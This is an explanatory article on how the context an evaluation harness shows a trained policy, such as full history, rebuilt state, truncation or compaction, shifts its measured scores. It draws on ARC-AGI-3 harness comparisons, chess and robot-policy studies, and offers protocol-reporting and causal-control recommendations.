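# How the context shown at inference changes a trained policy's measured performance, and how to separate that effect from the policy's mechanism

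## Why one trained model can get two different scores

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In machine learning, it is usually a trained model, such as a language model that operates a web browser, a transformer (the neural-network design behind language models) that plays chess, or the controller of a robot arm. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An evaluator then runs the policy on a set of tasks and scores the results. Many of these tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and at each step software assembles the model's input, called the context. The context might hold the whole record of the run so far, only a description of the current state, or something in between.

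*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that one model's best score on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7% when the software carried forward only the notes the model had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long conversations. An evaluator who sees such a difference has to work out what caused it, and may also want to know whether it reveals anything about the policy's *mechanism*, the internal computation that produces the behaviour.

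### One step of a game, shown five ways

A small invented game will help define the terms. A robot moves on a grid with columns A to D and rows 1 to 4, with row 1 at the bottom. It starts on A1. A key is on C1 and a door is on C3, and the robot wins by reaching the door with the key. At every step, the model receives the rules, which include the positions of the key and the door.

The *state* is everything about the environment's current condition that affects what happens next. In this game, it consists of the robot's square and whether the robot holds the key. An *observation* is the part of the state that the policy receives at one step; for now, we assume it contains both facts. The *history* is the record of earlier observations and actions, along with the model's reasoning if the software around the model keeps it. That software, called the *harness*, builds the model's context, passes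 the model's actions to the environment and records the score. Every harness contains a *context protocol*, the rule that turns the history and the current state into the input the model receives at each step.

By step 4 the robot has moved right twice and picked up the key. The table shows the part of the model's input that comes after the rules at that step, under five protocols.

| Context protocol | Input at step 4 |
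|---|---|
| Cumulative context | At A1, empty-handed: moved right. At B1, empty-handed: moved right. At C1, empty-handed: picked up the key. Now at C1, holding the key. |
| Rebuilt context | Now at C1, holding the key. |
| Fresh prefix | At A1, empty-handed. At B1, empty-handed. At C1, empty-handed. Now at C1, holding the key. |
| Truncation (room for one earlier step) | At C1, empty-handed: picked up the key. Now at C1, holding the key. |
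| Compaction | Summary: the robot went to C1 and fetched the key. Now at C1, holding the key. |

*Cumulative context* appends every step to one growing input. *Rebuilt context* discards the history and writes a new input from the current state at each step. *Fresh prefix* keeps whatever the user or the environment supplied and removes the model's own earlier replies, including its moves.

*Truncation* and *compaction* shorten a cumulative context that has grown too long. The four short lines in the table stand in for such a context. Truncation drops the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded a conversation's oldest messages once it passed 175,000 characters. Compaction replaces the older part with a summary.

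The last sentence of the input and the correct move, up, are the same in every row. Only the material before that sentence differs.

The same contrast appears in office work. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) describes a stock-keeping dialogue in which turn 7 is a report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and turn 8 is a question about how many crates of it the warehouse now holds. Under cumulative context, the model gets all eight turns, including its own earlier answers, with the wrong ones unmarked. Under rebuilt context, it gets the question and a single current ledger line written by an exact solver.

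### A score for a policy and a protocol together

Write s_t for the state at step t and h_t for the history up to that point. A context protocol is then a function g, and the context at step t is

c_t = g(h_t, s_t).

Cumulative context is the function that returns the history with the present observation added at the end. Rebuilt context is a function that ignores h_t. Given the context, the policy π assigns a probability π(a | c_t) to each available action a. The harness draws one, the environment moves to a new state, the history grows by an entry, and the loop runs again until the task ends. The score is an average over such runs:

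J(π, g) = E[R(s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, …)],

where R is the benchmark's scoring rule and the average E covers both chance events in the environment and the policy's own random sampling.

The weights enter this formula only through π. If g changes while the weights stay fixed, the model receives different inputs, may choose different actions, and may end up in different states. J is therefore defined only for a given g. The *protocol gap* between two protocols g₁ and g₂ is J(π, g₁) − J(π, g₂), with the same weights, tasks and scoring rule.

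*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) builds the same idea into its definition of a policy, which combines the model with a function that encodes the state as a context and a function that decodes the model's reply into an action. Different replies can produce the same action, such as a click, so the probability of that action is the sum of those replies' probabilities. Because the policy includes both functions, "fixed weights do not fix the semantic policy". *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of language models on medical tasks, defines an agent as a pair of one model and one harness.

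*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes a stronger version of the claim. It argues that people read a benchmark score as a fact about the model, the benchmark or the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. Its evidence includes swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, while papers report shifts of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances. Those swings come from replacing whole harnesses, including their tools and retry rules, so they don't provide an estimate of the effect of context alone.

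The claim also seems slightly too strong. An evaluator can meaningfully compare models by fixing one g for all of them. But the conclusion has to specify g, because one model can beat another under cumulative context and lose to it under rebuilt context.

### What a complete state makes unnecessary

There is a well-known reason to think that the history should not matter. A state is complete, or has the *Markov property*, when the probabilities of the next state and the next reward depend only on the present state and the action:

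P(next state, reward | s_t, a_t, h_t) = P(next state, reward | s_t, a_t).

When this holds, at least one optimal policy ignores the history. We can show this by working backwards from the end of the task. With one step left, the expected reward of each action depends only on the state, so the best action and the best obtainable reward do too. With two steps left, each action brings some reward now and leads to some next state, and the best reward obtainable from there depends only on that next state. The best action therefore still depends only on the current state. The same reasoning extends to any number of remaining steps. (If the task has a step limit, the number of steps left counts as part of the state.) The robot on C1 with the key should go up whether it came straight from A1 or wandered about first.

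When the state is complete and both protocols put it in the context, the best possible policy for that environment therefore scores the same under both. A gap in an actual policy's scores must then come from how that policy responds to the two different inputs, not from missing information about the state.

Learned policies respond differently to two contexts that describe the same state because a neural network computes its output from its whole input. To give the same output for both, the network must have learned to ignore the differences between them. The architecture doesn't enforce this, and training on only one kind of context provides no examples from which to learn it.

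Mu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks and then reversed the order of the fields in its observation. The contents of the fields, the actions and the rewards stayed the same. The tasks were small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly, which confirmed that the reversal didn't change it. But the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, and its most probable action changed at 52.0% of the states. When they instead showed the menu of actions as a list, the most probable action changed at 9.2% of the states and the success rate was 86.0%. It would have been hard to predict which edit would hurt performance.

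That experiment tested the layout of an observation, not the history before it, and used only one small model. It still shows that a policy's choice can change when the state and the optimal action stay the same. To test history, Şenol gave GPT-4o-mini, an older model, 48 mathematics problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. The model solved 89.6% of them under fresh prefix and 68.8% when its own earlier replies stayed in the context, although the user had supplied the same information both times. Şenol does not attribute the whole difference to the content of the replies, because keeping them also lengthens the context and shifts the position of everything else in it.

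### When "the current state" leaves something out

So far we have assumed that the observation gives the complete state, and an evaluator can easily be wrong about that. Suppose the observation in the grid game reports the robot's square but not what it carries. At step 3 the robot is on C1 without the key and should pick it up, while at step 4 it is on C1 with the key and should go up. Under rebuilt context the model receives the same input at both steps, so it must give the same action probabilities at both. A policy that always makes the same choice for the same input can never win, because it either keeps trying to pick up the key or leaves C1 without it. Under cumulative context the input at step 4 also includes the earlier pick-up, so the game is easy again.

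In a real example from chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to estimate the value of each legal move from the current position. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its input was a FEN string, the standard one-line description of a chess position. The string gives the placement of the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights, any square open to an en passant capture (a special pawn capture), and two move counters.

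A FEN string doesn't fully describe the state of a chess game, because a game counts as drawn when the same position occurs three times and the string doesn't list earlier positions. Two games can have the same pieces on the same squares, yet a rook move that keeps a winning advantage in one can bring about a draw in the other.

Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this outside the network. Before the policy moves, their code checks whether a move would complete a threefold repetition, and if so, it sets that move's estimated chance of winning to 50%. This check uses the game record, so the history affects the choice of move through the harness, while the network's input stays the same. The fix is only partial because the policy still cannot plan ahead to avoid lines in which the opponent forces the repetition.

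The same chess policy also failed to finish some games that it had all but won, and this failure has a different source. In an overwhelming position several moves receive the top value, so that a mate in three and a mate in five look alike to the network. With no record of its earlier moves, the policy could alternate between winning plans without completing any of them, and now and then it drew or even lost. Nothing about the board was missing here. A perfect policy that always took the fastest mate would have needed no memory, whereas a record of earlier moves could have kept this imperfect one to a single plan. History can therefore be useful to a learned policy even where the Markov property makes it useless to an ideal one. (Ruoss and colleagues did not run the same weights with and without the game record, so their work gives no figure for a protocol gap.)

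A state can also be incomplete because the policy lacks information about the task's rules. This is normal in in-context reinforcement learning, where a model with frozen weights has to improve at an unfamiliar task using only its own record of states, actions and rewards. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write such a policy as π(a | s, C), where C is that growing record. The environment has the Markov property, so someone who knew its rules could act from the current state alone, but the policy has to infer them from C. Zhang and colleagues restore the Markov property by treating the pair (s, C) as one enlarged state. Rebuilding the context from s alone would remove the information the policy needs to adapt.

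Whether the state is complete changes how to read a protocol gap. If it is incomplete, cumulative context may win simply because it contains facts that rebuilt context lacks, and then even the best policy would show a gap. Mu and colleagues keep this apart from the policy's own failings by writing its return, the total reward it collects, as a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the best return that any policy could reach under a given harness. The mismatch is what this particular policy loses through its own choices. (Their return also includes a charge for departing from a reference model.)

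### How a small difference per step becomes a large one per task

Mu and colleagues saw the most probable action change at half of the states, but a much smaller change can shift a score. If a task requires n independent steps to all succeed, each with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. Over 50 steps, if switching protocols lowers a policy's accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.95, its probability of completing the task falls from about 0.61 to about 0.08.

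| Steps in the task | Success at 0.99 per step | Success at 0.95 per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.599 | 0.306 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.077 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.006 | 0.360 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.000 | 0.134 |

The difference peaks at about 40 steps and then shrinks, because on very long tasks the policy nearly always fails under either protocol. The same effect per step can therefore look large on one benchmark and small on another just because the tasks differ in length.

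In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length and find that success drops to a chosen level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at an accuracy p of 0.99 and 14 steps at 0.95.

Sinha and colleagues adopt the assumptions behind this arithmetic for illustration, then find that they don't hold for real models. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as one new word appeared per turn, without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn. If its accuracy had stayed at 0.99 per turn, it would have had an 86% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its success rate had instead fallen below 50% by then, because its accuracy per turn declined as the run went on.

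In other tasks, pⁿ is instead too pessimistic, because a robot that steps left by mistake can step right again. The formula therefore explains why protocol gaps can be large, but measuring them requires running the policy to the end of the task under each protocol. In those runs, the first action that differs usually puts the robot on a different square, so it faces different decisions in each run from then on.

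## Choosing the protocols and writing them down

Two evaluators can both use cumulative context and still send a model different inputs. They may differ in whether they keep the model's reasoning in the record after each move, and in whether they end the run or drop the oldest part of the record when it exceeds the model's context limit. Evaluators therefore need to write out each protocol before the first run, in enough detail that someone else could rebuild the exact input at any step.

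### A checklist, filled in for two harnesses

The puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is a useful case because its maintainer, the ARC Prize Foundation, publishes scores under two harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter. At each turn the model receives a frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and chooses an action without being told the rules or the goal.

The first column below is a checklist for any protocol. The other two columns draw on ARC Prize's testing policy and two papers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the benchmark, and *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) ran both harnesses with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

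| What to record | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Observations that stay in the context | All frames, as text, up to the length limit | All frames up to the length limit, then a summary |
| Actions and visible replies that stay | All, up to the length limit | All up to the length limit, then a summary |
| Reasoning that stays | None | All up to the length limit, then a summary |
| Message roles and format | One plain-text format for every provider | Each provider's own conversation format |
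| Length limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens (in the Gemini runs) |
| What happens at the limit | The harness drops the oldest turns | The model writes a summary, which replaces the history |
| Instruction to take notes | Yes | No |
| Tools | None by default | None by default |
| Step budget | Five times the human action count on each level | Same |
| Time budget | 12 hours per run | Same |
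| Sampling settings | Model, reasoning effort and token limits, in a public configuration file | Same |
| Runs per setting | One | One |

Both harnesses fall between a purely cumulative protocol and a purely rebuilt one, because they carry history from step to step but don't keep it in full. Standard accumulates frames and visible replies, but leaves out the reasoning and truncates the history. Provider Adapter accumulates everything and then compacts it.

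The two harnesses also differ in the reasoning, the message format, the length limit, the treatment of history beyond that limit, and the instruction to take notes. A difference between their scores can therefore be attributed only to the combination, although Lencevicius has tried to separate the effects by changing one component at a time.

Short labels leave out some of this. ARC Prize's description of the Standard harness mentions only the model's chosen notes, but Standard also resends past frames and moves. The same description would also fit a harness that sent only the notes.

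### Where small settings matter

*Message roles* are labels that show whether each part of the input comes from the developer, the user or the model. A harness can present the same history as a series of labeled messages or as one long block of text. Lencevicius compared the two formats in a synthetic test where the model had to recall a fact that was still in its context. OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna answered correctly in 399 of 400 conversations and in all 400 single-block versions. The format made almost no difference, but the task was so easy that a difference was unlikely to show.

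The evaluator should also record how the harness reads replies. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the ARC-AGI-3 software accepts either free text that contains an action's name or a structured reply with exactly one action, and it prompts the model again when a structured reply is invalid. Each retry gives the model another chance to produce a valid reply, and a failed reply that stays in the context changes the next input.

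The length limit needs a unit. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 frames. For comparison, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took about 490 actions on a single level of one game. OpenAI's own version of the harness set the limit at 175,000 *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model processes. OpenAI considers the two limits close because its software turns most of the grid text into one token per character. Another company's software may split the same text differently.

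A protocol that records only "compaction" leaves out settings that can end a run. Lencevicius tested a hybrid harness that wrote summaries but didn't replay reasoning, and three of its runs ended because the summary came back empty four times in a row. The model's reasoning had used up the 8,192 tokens that the harness allowed for the whole summary request. ARC Prize later removed that cap from its harness because of the same failure.

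A single sentence in the instructions can also change what a protocol preserves. Standard deletes the reasoning, so what the model works out is kept only if the model also writes it in the visible reply. The original system prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." But ARC Prize noticed that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action, such as "ACTION1", which left them no notes to carry forward.

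In June 2026 it rewrote the prompt to invite the model to include "any context you want to carry forward". It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it expected that to cost about $40,000. Scores from before and after the change therefore come from different protocols, although both appeared as official results.

Equal budgets can still favour one protocol. In Lencevicius's runs, the median time per model call was between 51 and 176 seconds under Standard and between 9 and 32 seconds under Provider Adapter, so the same time budget allowed far fewer moves under Standard. Two of the four Standard runs that counted towards the results ended at the 12-hour limit.

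Sampling settings include the exact model version, the temperature (which controls how random the model's choices are), the reasoning effort (how much it works through before replying), the maximum reply length and the dates of the runs. Lencevicius ran the configurations on different days with a model that had no dated version, so an unannounced update could have affected only some of the runs.

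### The published gaps

ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success. If a typical human player needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the level's score is

S = (min(1.15, h/a))²,

and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit, so a protocol that forces it to keep rediscovering the rules can lower its score even when it wins.

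The step budget adds to this effect because the levels come in order. A model that runs out of actions on level 2 never plays levels 3 to 5, which carry 12/15 of the weight. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the credit lost to the budget as negligible because the score falls so steeply. That is true of a single level, since one finished at five times the human count would earn only 4%, but it leaves out the levels the model never reaches. The budget therefore lowers the score most under whichever protocol makes the model slow to learn.

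In July 2026 OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort on the benchmark's 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% under the official harness and 38.3% under OpenAI's version, which retained the reasoning and used compaction. The second run also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reported the two changes together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

GPT-6 Astra's best scores, 62.7% (Standard) and 99.9% (Provider Adapter), come from the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished but has to send to model providers during testing. ARC Prize also published the scores and costs at every level of reasoning effort. The gap column below is the difference between the two scores at each level.

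| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
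| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores under Standard and Provider Adapter differ by 37.2 points, but the Standard score used maximum effort and the Provider Adapter score used high effort. When both harnesses are compared at the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. Readers can't see this range if a report gives only the best score under each harness.

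Nearly all of the variation is in the Standard column, because Provider Adapter scores are close to the maximum at every level of effort. The benchmark therefore can't show whether more reasoning still helps under Provider Adapter. Under Standard, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which Standard keeps. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and because ARC Prize scores a single run per setting, chance may account for some of the difference.

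Provider Adapter also cost less at every effort level. ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times faster on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved across the public and semi-private sets.

The GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gaps do not establish a trend, because the models, the games and the harness details all differ. It is also unclear which set of games is harder, since ARC Prize described the public games as easier in April and June 2026, but its testing policy now describes them as harder. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% as its official result, which fits the earlier description.

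Press coverage mixed these conditions anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the most widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from Provider Adapter and the second from the official harness of the time, which discarded reasoning. Under Standard, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%, which is still a large improvement but much smaller than that comparison suggested.

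### Which score is the right one?

OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match the conditions under which a model trains and works. Its models train with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, and with a summary when the conversation grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run them the same way. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound for anyone who wants to predict how a model will perform in those products. (It does not by itself establish that a mismatch with training caused the gap.)

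The argument is less helpful for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's 38.3% was higher than the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* noted that OpenAI hadn't used the official test environment. The same article says ARC Prize may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage by testing them through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

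ARC Prize holds that every model should face the same minimal interface and decide for itself what to write down. It expects a future general intelligence to be able to solve the games that way. It distrusts more elaborate harnesses partly because of an early experiment, in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses are a poor way to measure general progress, because success on some games doesn't transfer to others.

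That experiment is weak evidence against retaining reasoning or using compaction, since neither contains any knowledge of the games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet drew this distinction in response to OpenAI's results, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every user of a provider's interface can switch on. He said that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue" but is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

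*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for a shared interface. The paper compares such an interface to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air's speed, density and temperature fixed so that only the wing's shape varies. It argues that applying one harness identically to every model is enough to make the remaining differences in score reflect the models.

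An identical interface can still suit one model's usual way of responding better than another's, as happened with the original ARC-AGI-3 prompt. Every model received the same prompt, but GPT and Gemini models carried forward much less than the others because they replied with only actions. A ranking under a shared harness is reproducible, but it measures how well models work with that harness.

ARC Prize announced in September 2026 that it would report results from both harnesses under separate labels. Standard is for comparing models under one minimal interface. Provider Adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the context management its provider designed for it. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating a finished product.

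This seems like the right resolution, although the Standard score is easy to overinterpret because it depends heavily on whether a model writes useful notes when the harness deletes the rest of its thinking. Someone choosing a model for long tasks in its provider's own software would learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

### Fixing the protocol before scoring

An evaluator who tries many protocols on the scored tasks and then reports the most interesting pair will find a gap even if all the protocols work equally well. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks under every one of 12 protocols. By luck alone, the best protocol will score about 61% on average and the worst about 39%, so an evaluator who reports those two will show a gap of more than 20 points.

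The remedy is to choose the protocols on tasks that won't be scored. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) did this with mazes containing keys, doors, switches and gates, setting 15 aside from the 50 to be scored. It then tested three models that take both images and text on those 15 mazes under 12 conditions, a baseline and 11 variants that each changed one thing about it.

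In the baseline, the model received an image and a text description of the current state, along with images of the three previous states. Each input was a new, self-contained message, so the baseline was close to a rebuilt context with a short memory. These were some of the results:

| Change from the baseline | Mazes solved, out of 45 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Show only the current frame, with no history | 14 |
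| Replace the previous frames with a text summary | 17 |
| Accumulate chat history over three turns | 15 |
| Remove the text description of the current state | 5 |
| Give directions as north, south, east and west | 12 |
| Ask for all the actions at once | 11 |
| Switch on extended thinking | 30 |

Removing the history roughly halved the number of solved mazes, and so did presenting recent turns as an accumulated chat. The wording of the prompt hardly mattered. A shorter prompt also led to 27 solves, and a longer one that explained every mechanism led to 25. With only 45 attempts per condition, chance could easily explain a difference of two or three solves, but not the fall from 27 to 5.

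The researchers then fixed a protocol with extended thinking, the short prompt and no text description of the state. They knew that omitting the description had produced the worst result in the sweep, but they wanted to test whether a model could work out the effect of an action by comparing images. The three models succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts on the 50 scored mazes, and the researchers warn readers not to treat this as a measure of ability independent of the protocol.

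Fixing the protocol early made the low scores interpretable, since nobody could have chosen it to suit the results. However, the sweep changed one setting at a time, while the final protocol changed three, and the researchers didn't test that combination on the held-out mazes. An evaluator with the budget should run the complete protocol on those mazes once before scoring.

A comparison of two protocols also depends on the effort spent on each. If an evaluator spends a week improving the summary instructions for compaction and leaves truncation at its default settings, the gap between their scores will partly reflect that extra work. Both protocols should get the same number of trials on the held-out tasks.

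Plans also change for legitimate reasons, such as a bug that appears only in long runs. Lencevicius froze the hypotheses, thresholds and main analyses on October 1, 2026, before the first paid run, and then published a dated list of every departure from the plan, noting which ones came after some results were known. One of these was the increase in the summary limit after the empty summaries. Readers can therefore recalculate the results without that change.

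### What to publish with the score

Runs may depart from the written protocol, so readers need a record of what happened as well as the plan. For example, ARC Prize's testing policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above cost more than that.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a standard format for that record. A *rollout* is one complete run of an agent on a task. The card preserves the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the timing and any failures. It also includes the rule used to turn these records into a score and lists whatever that rule left out. When Masters et al. applied different scoring rules to the same saved outputs, the reported score changed by as much as 20.9 percentage points. If two teams each ran one of the protocols, a gap of that size between the protocols could therefore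 come from differences in scoring.

Zhu and colleagues add that a shared evaluation framework should have version numbers, and that authors should report the version with every score and not directly compare scores across versions. Version numbers would have separated the ARC-AGI-3 results from before and after the June prompt change. Zhu and colleagues also want authors to report the number of steps, the tokens used and the time taken separately, alongside accuracy.

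The most useful record for comparing protocols is the exact input at every step, c_t in the earlier notation. An evaluator can't always reconstruct it from the actions and frames, because a summary or a dropped message may have changed it. ARC Prize's software shortens long outputs before sending them to the central server but keeps the model's full responses in local recordings, so the local recordings are the ones to preserve.

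Failed runs need particular care. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped them without a visible count, while others counted them as ordinary failures. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that if a model can't produce a full set of outputs, the remaining tasks count as incorrect.

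The rule for counting crashed runs can change which protocol scores higher, because some protocols crash more often than others. In another invented example with 100 tasks, a policy under cumulative context solves 60, fails 15 and crashes on 25 because the input grows too long. Under rebuilt context, it solves 70, fails 30 and never crashes. If crashes count as failures, rebuilt context scores higher, 70% to 60%. If the evaluator drops the crashed runs, cumulative context scores higher, 80% to 70%.

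## Listing the possible causes and checking the training context

Suppose an evaluator runs the same policy under two specified protocols and finds a gap in measured performance. The table lists five possible causes and, for each, the results to expect if it is responsible and a control that can test it.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One protocol loses information that the task requires | Putting the missing facts back closes the gap, and retraining without them does not | Add the facts to the context that lacks them |
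| One context is longer | Uninformative text lowers the score too | Padding |
| The policy copies its earlier actions | Changing the recorded actions changes the next action, even in the same state | Random-action probe |
| The policy's earlier errors mislead it | In the same state, it chooses worse after a history with errors than after a clean one | Same-state comparison |
| The context has a form unlike the training data | The policy scores best under the protocol closest to its training, and retraining on the other one closes the gap | Run the training format as a reference and, where possible, retrain |

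Even a perfect policy would perform worse if the context left out relevant facts, as in the version of the grid game that hid whether the robot held the key. If this is the cause, the policy should score higher under whichever protocol keeps more of those facts.

Length alone could affect performance, regardless of what the extra text contains, because the network has to find the relevant part in more material.

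A cumulative context also contains the policy's own moves. If the robot has moved right three times, the policy may move right again because those moves in the context make another one likely, whatever square the robot is on.

An error in the record can also mislead the model without making it repeat earlier moves. If the model once wrote that the door is on D3 when it is elsewhere, it may make sensible moves towards the wrong square.

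Finally, the policy may have rarely or never received this form of context in training. This can lower the score under whichever protocol is less like the training. An evaluator should check the training context before running the other controls, because it determines which protocol to use as the baseline.

### How training makes one kind of context familiar

Training has its own context protocol, a rule g_train that produces the contexts the model is trained on. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and weight updates make the actions from successful runs more likely. Both methods adjust π(a_t | c_t), the probability of an action given a context, but neither directly checks how the policy behaves in contexts that g_train doesn't produce.

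For a language model, the rule that takes the least compute is to process a whole run in one forward pass, which sends the text through the network once. The network predicts each action from everything before it, and a mask restricts learning to the model's own actions. One pass over a 50-step run therefore trains 50 decisions, all under cumulative context.

Another option is to make every step a separate training example with its own prompt. In *SWE-AGILE*, Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a coding agent whose harness keeps all observations and actions but replaces older reasoning with short digests. Training on the whole run at once would have let the model use old reasoning that the harness later hides, so they cut each run into "snapshots". Each snapshot contains the input exactly as the harness would build it at that step, and the model learns only from the current response.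 The disadvantage is that training processes much of the same text many times.

Robot policies often use a fixed window, so the network never receives more than the last few steps. Training with a ten-step window usually trains the network on shorter histories too, because it predicts the first action in the window from one observation, the second from two, and so on.

Researchers use the term *training-inference mismatch* for a difference between the context in training and the context in use. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) instead uses it for discrepancies between the software that runs a model during reinforcement learning and the software that updates the model.

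### Applying the same truncation in training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found a context mismatch in the usual way of training agents to use tools. Harnesses often truncate long histories when agents are in use, but many training frameworks process each completed run in one forward pass over its full history. Their system, Agent World Model, generates simulated services such as shops and travel sites, where a language model practises tasks of up to 20 turns.

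In simplified form, each training update increases

A · Σ_t log π(a_t | c_t),

where A measures how much better the run scored than other attempts at the same task. In full-history training, c_t contains every observation and action so far. Wang and colleagues kept the formula but truncated the context in the same way as the harness. With a window of three, it becomes

c_t = (o_{t−2}, a_{t−2}, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

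where o is an observation. At step 10 the model trains on observations 8 to 10 and actions 8 and 9, which is also what it will receive at step 10 in use.

They tested the change by training a 4-billion-parameter model each way and running both versions with and without truncation. The table gives success rates on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

| Context in training | Run with the last three steps | Run with the full history |
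|---|---|---|
| Last three steps | 22.57% | 9.35% |
| Full history | 16.10% | 15.92% |

On the same tasks, truncation beats cumulative context by 13.2 points for the version of the model trained with truncated context and by 0.2 points for the other version. The second result doesn't support the conclusion that long histories harm tool use in general, which an evaluator might draw from the first version alone.

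One plausible reason the mismatch hurt only one version is that full-history training includes short histories at the start of every run, whereas training on three steps never includes a long one.

The full-history version may also be robust because its training had too little effect to tie its behaviour to any particular context. The model scored 15.83% on τ²-bench before any of this training, so full-history training barely changed its score. Its score rose from 54.92 to 55.35 on one of the other two benchmarks and stayed at 6.15 on the other. The robustness of the full-history version is therefore weak evidence that full-history training produces robust policies.

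### Relying on history and needing it

If a policy does worse when an evaluator removes its history, the task may require that history, or the policy may have learned to rely on it without needing it. Telling these causes apart requires training another policy without the history.

Let J(m, n) be the score of a policy that trained with m steps of context and runs with n. The loss from cutting ten steps to one then splits into two parts:

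J(10, 10) − J(10, 1) = [J(10, 10) − J(1, 1)] + [J(1, 1) − J(10, 1)].

The part in the first brackets is the loss that remains after retraining. The rest is the loss that retraining removes.

In *WorldToken*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured all three scores for robot policies trained by imitation on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task. Policies trained and run with ten steps of context succeeded 48.3% of the time. When the same policies were given only the present step, success fell to 27.9%. New policies trained and run with one step reached 47.2%, so retraining recovered about 19 of the 20 points lost. The original policies therefore depended heavily on history that was hardly necessary for these tasks.

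They repeated the comparison at other lengths:

| Steps shown when running | Trained on ten steps | Trained on the same number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 47% |
| 2 | 35% | 48% |
| 5 | 48% | 51% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% |

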